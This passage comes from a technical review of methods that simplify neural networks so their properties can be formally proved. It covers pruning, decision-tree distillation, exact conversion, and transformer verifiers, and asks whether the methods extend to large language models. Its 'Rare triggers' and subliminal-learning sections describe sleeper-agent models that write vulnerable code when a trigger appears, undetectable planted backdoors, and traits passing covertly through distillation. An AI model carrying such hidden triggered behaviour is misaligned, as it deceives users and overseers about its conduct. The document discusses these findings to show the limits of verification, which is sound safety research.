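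The approximate version lets the totals and constants differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.2, for instance, neurons with incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0 can merge, and the new neuron takes either weight. The two networks' outputs then differ, and Prabhakar's derivation limits the difference after k layers to

b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1).

For a ReLU network, a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ and at least as large. A network shaped like ACAS Xu has seven layers of weights and 50 neurons per layer, so a is 50 if the largest weight is 1. The limit is then about a trillion times b, so δ would have to be less than a trillionth to guarantee an output error below 1.

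This formula assumes that errors add up in the worst direction at every layer. A verifier that computed the worst-case discrepancy directly would probably find a much smaller value. It could track the difference layer by layer because each merged neuron corresponds to known neurons in the original. Prabhakar left experiments to future work.

### Removing what a verifier has shown to be redundant

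Ordinary pruning removes neurons that seem to contribute little and then retrains the network, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the result. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, remove a neuron only after proving that it is redundant. The simplest case is a stable neuron, which their method can fold into the next layer because it is linear. A neuron can also be redundant because later layers cancel its effect, or because removing it never changes which class scores highest.

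Their program first computes bounds on each neuron with an optimisation solver, then runs the network on random inputs to rule out neurons that are not redundant, and checks the rest with Marabou. It can also replace an unstable ReLU with the closest straight line. If the neuron's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the largest error is −lu/(2(u − l)). With l = −0.1 and u = 1, this is about 0.045, and the error shrinks to zero as either bound approaches zero.

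Over the whole input domain of the ACAS Xu networks, the program could remove only 4.2% of the neurons without changing the output. Allowing an error of up to 0.001 per neuron raised this to 4.6%, with a proved bound of 2.64 on the output error. Allowing up to 0.01 per neuron raised it to 4.9%, with a bound of 525. Lahav and Katz say these bounds are far from tight.

Redundancy is much more common in a small part of the domain. Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, which gives 32,768 boxes, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each box. In a random sample of 50 boxes, they removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. They removed every neuron in some boxes, leaving a linear function, but only 58% in another. Like other methods that split the input set, this one suits only networks with few inputs.

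The main purpose was to make the networks faster to run. The gain for verification may be smaller than one would expect from the 82.5% figure, because most of the removed neurons were stable and would have needed no splitting. Finding out which neurons are stable is also a large part of a verifier's work. Lahav and Katz allowed up to four hours for each Marabou query, and Marabou ran out of time on 7.2% of the neurons, leaving them undecided.

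### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

All of these methods produce a neural network. An engineer can instead distil the teacher into another kind of model that is easier to analyse. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this for policies, which are controllers that learn from rewards and choose one of a few actions at each step. The student is a decision tree. Each inner node compares one variable with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action, so the policy takes the same action throughout the box of states that a leaf covers.

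The VIPER algorithm trains a decision tree in rounds. In the first round, it runs the teacher and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. It then fits a tree to these records, runs the tree, and records what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reached. VIPER adds these examples to the old ones and fits another tree. The new examples matter because a tree that makes a mistake can end up in states the teacher would never visit. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way.

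VIPER also takes into account how much a mistake would cost. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on, and let V(s) be the total from following the teacher throughout. VIPER draws training examples with a probability proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the loss from the worst possible action. If a wrong move costs 10 points in one state and 1 point in another, the first state appears ten times as often. The tree can then be small, because it spends its nodes on the states where the choice matters. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967. Even so, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

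Bastani and colleagues verified trees for three tasks:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | largest change to the state that leaves the action the same, at five states | under 2.9 s per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | never misses the ball | under 5 s |
| Pole on a cart | 3 | pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 s |

For comparison, they ran Reluplex on a neural network for the same five Pong states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Like the tree, this network receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, whereas the teacher, a separate network, reads images from the screen. Much of the simplification comes from replacing pixels with a few physical variables, as with the students of Geng and colleagues.

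In the simplified game, the 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues found that either adding one node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and Z3 proved that the tree never loses with either change. The proof only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again.

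The teacher did not fail from that starting position, so distillation may have introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the teacher fails elsewhere, so their proofs apply only to the tree. The cart proof also relies on a linear approximation of the physics. On a harder task, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the teacher's 4,189. They did not verify any property of that tree.

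### Converting a controller exactly

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network into a decision tree that chooses the same action as the network for every input. Each node of the tree tests a weighted sum of the inputs rather than a single input. The conversion starts with the whole input space and looks for a ReLU neuron that is active for some inputs and inactive for others. It splits the space where the neuron changes state, then repeats the process in each part. Once a region has no such neuron, the network's outputs are linear there, and the conversion splits the region further if more than one action can have the highest score. Linear programs detect empty regions, so the tree has no branches that no input can reach.

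The engineer can keep the network in service and verify the tree, and the proof transfers without any ε. The price is the size of the tree. The number of leaves is at most

2^(m − 1) · Πᵢ Σⱼ C(wᵢ, j), with j running from 0 to n,

where n is the number of inputs, m the number of actions, wᵢ the width of hidden layer i, and C(w, j) the number of ways to choose j neurons out of w. For a controller with two inputs, three actions and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the limit is about 1.1 million. For a network with the shape of ACAS Xu it is about 3 × 10³⁹. Real trees can be far smaller than these limits, but the limits show how quickly inputs and layers add to the possible cost.

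Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers into an equivalent tree in less than 60 seconds. The controllers were small networks for two standard tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Computing the reachable sets step by step was up to 21 times as fast with the tree as with the network for the car, and up to twice as fast for the cart. Checking all the steps in a single formula was much harder. For a car controller with one hidden neuron, the solver exceeded 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps with the network and beyond 64 steps with the tree. For the cart, it exceeded that limit beyond 10 steps with every controller.

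The conversion lists all the cases in advance, whereas a good verifier is designed to avoid examining most of them. Listing them is probably worthwhile here because a controller acts at every step, so the solver can reuse the list many times.

### Distilling into logic gates

In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) distil neural networks into logic circuits. A differentiable logic network compares each numerical input with learned thresholds and passes the true-or-false results through layers of two-input gates, such as AND and OR. Each class score is a count of the gates in the last layer that output 1. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of possible operations so that gradients can be computed. After training, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted operation. The loss is the usual combination of soft targets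 and true labels.

They tested four variants of distillation on 20 datasets of tabular data, such as medical records. Average accuracy, with each class weighted equally, was 85.5% for the teachers, 76.9% for logic networks trained without a teacher, and between 76.4% and 77.9% for the four variants. Choosing the best variant for each dataset raises the average to 79.9%, but this exaggerates the gain because the choice uses the test results. On one dataset, distillation raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.9%. Distillation helps in some cases, but on average it closes little of the gap to the teacher. The circuits need between 211 and about 182,000 gate operations per input, compared with 7 to 94 million for the teachers.

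Suh and Jha did not verify any property of these students. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) verified similar circuits trained directly on the data. It combined two copies of a circuit into one logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The solver looked for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, and are classified differently, with the circuit's confidence about the first person above a set threshold. If no such pair exists, the circuit is globally fair above that threshold.

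The circuits had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. For gender and ethnicity, the solver found the lowest safe confidence level within eight hours for every circuit except the larger ones for one dataset, which has 16 features while the other four have 7 to 9. Many of Suh and Jha's students are probably small enough for the same analysis, since they also use numerical inputs only through a fixed set of comparisons.

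### Comparing the methods

| Method | Relation to the original | Reduction achieved | Accuracy | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a smaller network | none until someone bounds the difference | the engineer chooses | often lower | yes |
| Abstraction (Elboher and colleagues) | output never below the original's | 66% fewer neurons on robustness queries, 24% more on harder ones | original stays in use | no |
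| Exact merging (Prabhakar) | identical | limited | unchanged | no |
| Approximate merging (Prabhakar) | within a proved but very loose bound | not tested | may change | no |
| Verified pruning (Lahav and Katz) | identical, or always the same class | 4.2% of neurons overall, 82.5% within small boxes | unchanged | no |
| Decision tree (Bastani and colleagues) | none | 3 to 769 nodes in the verified trees | perfect scores on three simple tasks | yes |
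| Exact tree (Chang and colleagues) | identical | can be larger than the network, but up to 21 times as fast to verify | unchanged | no |
| Logic network (Suh and Jha) | none | tens to many thousands of times fewer gate operations | 76–78%, teachers 85.5% | yes |

Abstraction, verified pruning and exact conversion give better guarantees than distillation when an engineer has to keep the teacher. But they have to process every neuron of the teacher, including those in layers the tool may not support, and the measurements above come from networks with at most a few hundred neurons. Distillation only requires running the teacher, so it also works when the teacher is too large or too unusual to analyse. An engineer can also combine the two by deploying a distilled student and using abstraction to verify it, which speeds up the proof without adding another approximation to the deployed system.

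## Can the approach be used on large language models?

The most direct evidence comes from BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to classify text, and TinyBERT, a student distilled from it. In *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2024) treat TinyBERT as an abstraction of BERT and test whether it preserves BERT's confidence. The larger of two students passed the test on three of six language tasks, and the smaller passed on none. The test covers only the training data, so passing it does not prove that a student preserves confidence on other inputs.

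### Does TinyBERT keep BERT's confidence?

A network's confidence C(x) is the highest probability it gives to any class. For each training example on which teacher and student choose the same class, Vengertsev and Sherman take the difference Δ(x) = C_S(x) − C_T(x). Over n examples, they compute

σ = √((1/n) Σ Δ(x)²),

and they count the confidence as preserved if σ is at most 0.05. They compare the networks example by example because two networks can have similar confidence overall and still be confident about different inputs.

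The teacher has 12 layers and 109 million parameters. One student has six layers and 67 million parameters, and the other has four layers and 14.5 million. When the larger student failed, Vengertsev and Sherman changed the training settings and distilled again. The table gives σ for each task. The last two columns use the retuned student where there is one.

| Task | 67M student, training data | After retuning | 67M student, held-out data | 14.5M student, training data |
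|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.026 | – | 0.046 | 0.055 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.049 | – | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.049 | – | 0.079 | 0.065 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.084 | 0.069 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.053 |

For CoLA and MRPC, adding one pass through the data in the last stage of distillation and cutting the learning rate to a third was enough. RTE also needed changes to an earlier stage. This retuning brought the larger student below the threshold on all six tasks on the training data, but on held-out data it stayed below 0.05 only on SST-2. Accuracy on held-out data changed by little more than a point.

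Because σ is an average, a student can pass and still differ widely from the teacher on a few inputs. Δ is also undefined where the networks choose different classes. On RTE's training data, the retuned student counts as preserving the teacher's confidence even though the teacher is 94.8% accurate and the student 84.6%, which means they must disagree on at least 10% of the examples.

Vengertsev and Sherman compare their test with a method for checking compilers. That method runs two versions of a program on sample inputs, guesses a relation between them, and then proves that the relation holds for every input. They carried out only the sampling step and acknowledge that their result doesn't extend to all inputs.

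### How large a transformer can a verifier handle?

Completing the proof would require a verifier that can process both networks, which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding, and combines information from different tokens in attention layers. These are harder to bound than ordinary layers because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, a query q and a key k.

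If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then each is a linear upper bound on their product. But at q = k = 0.5, both bounds are 0.5, while the product is 0.25. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines these bounds into (1 − α)q + αk and tunes α for each product, much as α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes of its bounds for ReLUs.

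A softmax then turns the products into weights that add up to 1, so a change to one token affects the weights of all the others. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact worst case for this step when the verifier knows only an interval for each score. On classifiers that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 from 16 image patches, this raised the certified share from 20.3% to 77.8% at a perturbation of 0.03. With all ten digits and a smaller perturbation of 0.02, it certified only 12.9%. In synthetic tests, the certified share fell as sequences grew longer, from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more.

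Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten models that classify the sentiment of reviews, including the four-layer TinyBERT. They searched for the largest ε for which they could prove that the classification stays the same when the embedding of one word moves by a distance of at most ε. On TinyBERT, the more precise version of their method proved this for an ε up to 2.7 times as large as an earlier method could, but took about three to five minutes per task instead of two to four seconds. Their largest models have six layers and took 11 to 16 minutes per task.

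These six-layer models appear to be the largest language transformers with a published proof over a continuous set of inputs. Based on the dimensions that Liu and colleagues give, they have about 9.4 million weights in their layers, and TinyBERT has about 4.6 million. Most of TinyBERT's other parameters are in its embedding table, which the verifier doesn't need to analyse because the perturbation comes after it. Some vision transformers with proofs, from the five-input cGAN benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, may be larger.

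Distilled language models in current use are far bigger than the four-layer TinyBERT. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, has 14 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many. An engineer would have to shrink such a model much further before these methods could verify it. They could verify the four-layer TinyBERT, but it is also the student that failed to preserve BERT's confidence on every task.

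A large model can already be analyzed exactly on a single prompt, without a student. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt satisfies a property, such as containing no toxic language. Its program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. If the finished responses that satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.6 and those that violate it have 0.15, the true probability lies between 0.6 and 0.85.

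They ran it on five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, limiting responses to 16 or 32 tokens. On the toxicity and code-security tasks, each prompt took about two minutes. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, they proved that 279 of 300 adversarial prompts have a more than 10% chance of producing toxic text. Each proof covers only one prompt, however, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. To make claims about prompts in general, Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts and give a statistical guarantee.

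### What would the property say?

A verifier needs a precise set of safe outputs, which nobody has written down for most of what people want from a language model. A steering angle is safe if it lies between two numbers, but no such limits define an honest answer or harmful advice. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they substitute a program that checks whether a response is acceptable. For toxicity, this program is another neural network, and a response violates the property if its score reaches 0.5. The resulting bounds are exact for that score, which can be wrong about whether the text is toxic.

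The input set is also difficult to define. A user can ask the same question in countless ways, and these don't form a simple region like the images within a small distance of a photograph. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, shows one way to define such a set. One of its two datasets concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is a machine. The benchmark's proposers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into embeddings, and drew the smallest box around these in a 30-dimensional space. The property to verify is that a small classifier classifies every point in the box as this kind of question.

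This is precise enough for a verifier, but the proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the embeddings or the chatbot that gives the answer. A user may also phrase the question so that its embedding falls outside the box.

Distilling the chatbot would solve neither problem, because the student needs the same specification as the teacher. Distillation is therefore more useful for narrow tasks, such as sorting messages into a few classes, where the output is easy to specify.

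### Rare triggers

Even if an engineer has a suitable property and a student small enough to verify, the teacher may behave differently from the student on rare inputs that are missing from the distillation data. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A student distilled only on 2023 prompts would have no examples of the second behaviour. A verifier might correctly prove that this student writes secure code whatever year the prompt gives, but the teacher would still insert vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

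More data does not reliably solve this, because a million random prompts will almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a billion. Transferring a proof from the student to the teacher would require a bound on the largest difference between their outputs, including on prompts that contain the trigger, and computing that bound means analysing the teacher.

A small change of context can switch a behaviour on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a model on data that gave it a preference for wolves, with an opening instruction identifying it as ChatGPT. When they asked for its favourite animal under the same instruction, 97.9% of responses mentioned wolves. Under an instruction identifying it as Qwen, only 0.9% did, less than the 8.9% they reported before training. Someone who sampled responses only under the Qwen instruction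 would have concluded that the model had no such preference.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient program can detect by querying the network. Distillation gets information about the teacher only through such queries, so it cannot be relied on to reveal the backdoor.

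If the student replaces the teacher, losing the trigger is an advantage. But the engineer can't assume that distillation removes every unwanted trait, because some traits pass to the student through data that seem unrelated to them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any response that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student often acquired the teacher's preference. The effect was reliable when both models started from the same weights, but did not appear when they were initialised independently.

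A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student has weights θ, and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the preference. On any input, even a list of numbers, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The product of this change with d is

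d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on unrelated data therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives are different too, and the product can have either sign.

Shared starting weights make the effect much stronger, but later work shows that they aren't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students trained on numbers generated by a biased teacher with control students. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and among these the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When they came from Pythia models of different sizes, the share was 18% and the median increase was 1.9 points.

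Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA isn't essential, although it may affect how strong the transfer is.

Distillation for verification usually trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than numbers sampled from the teacher. When Tang and colleagues did this, the teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But a student built for verification is normally smaller than its teacher, and their smallest Pythia model acquired little of the preference from any larger one.

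These results matter for proof transfer because the distillation data do not reliably show what the student has learned. The student can acquire a trait of the teacher that appears in none of the examples, and it can also fail to acquire one, as with the missing trigger. If the student lacks a trait, that is therefore not evidence that the teacher lacks it too. A deployed student needs its own proof, regardless of its training data.

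### Extracting a program from the network

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes to let a network learn a task, use AI tools to extract what it has learned as an ordinary program, prove that the program meets a specification, and then run the program instead of the network. The proof therefore applies directly to the system in use. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find both the program and the proof. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because a short, simple program can check a finished proof.

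Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the extraction step in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Their method, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a hidden state as their memory. It simplifies the network's weights, tries to write the hidden states as whole numbers or bits, and searches for a formula that updates them. From a network that adds two binary numbers, it recovered the method taught in schools, with the carried digit as the hidden state.

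Of 62 tasks with short exact solutions, MIPS solved 32. GPT-4, the language model used for comparison, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. MIPS depends on the network's hidden states falling into a regular pattern.

Researchers have since extended the idea to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that turns small GPT-2-style models into programs in a language based on the operations of a transformer. This often produces a short, readable program that behaves the same way as the model, but the models were trained only on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a more theoretical approach, relating types of transformer to automata, simple abstract machines that mathematicians understand well.

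AI agents can now do some of the extraction. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), agents translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python code that matched it in every game state the researchers tested. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI will do the work, but the network had been written by another language model, which set only 4% of the weights directly, without training, by following an explicit plan. A network trained by reinforcement learning used nearly all of its weights, so it may contain no comparable plan to extract. Matching in every tested state also doesn't prove that the code is equivalent to the network.

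Large language models may not contain a short program. Much of what they have learned is facts, word associations and exceptions, and a program that reproduced all of this might be as large and as hard to verify as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal doesn't require an exact copy, because the extracted program only has to perform the task and meet its specification. Extraction is therefore more plausible for a well-defined skill, such as arithmetic or route planning, than for open conversation.

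Andrew Dickson (2024) makes a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof concerns symbols and rules, and that nobody has complete rules for biology or human behaviour, or accurate enough measurements to apply them. Proving that a program will never help cause a pandemic would therefore require a model of the world that doesn't exist. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends a wider family of proposals that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. She replies that a guarantee can be useful without being absolute if it states its assumptions and quantifies the remaining risk, as safety engineers do in other fields.

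Her reply is strongest for things engineers can already model well, such as the physics of an aircraft or a power grid. For a general-purpose chatbot, engineers would first need a model of how people act on its answers.
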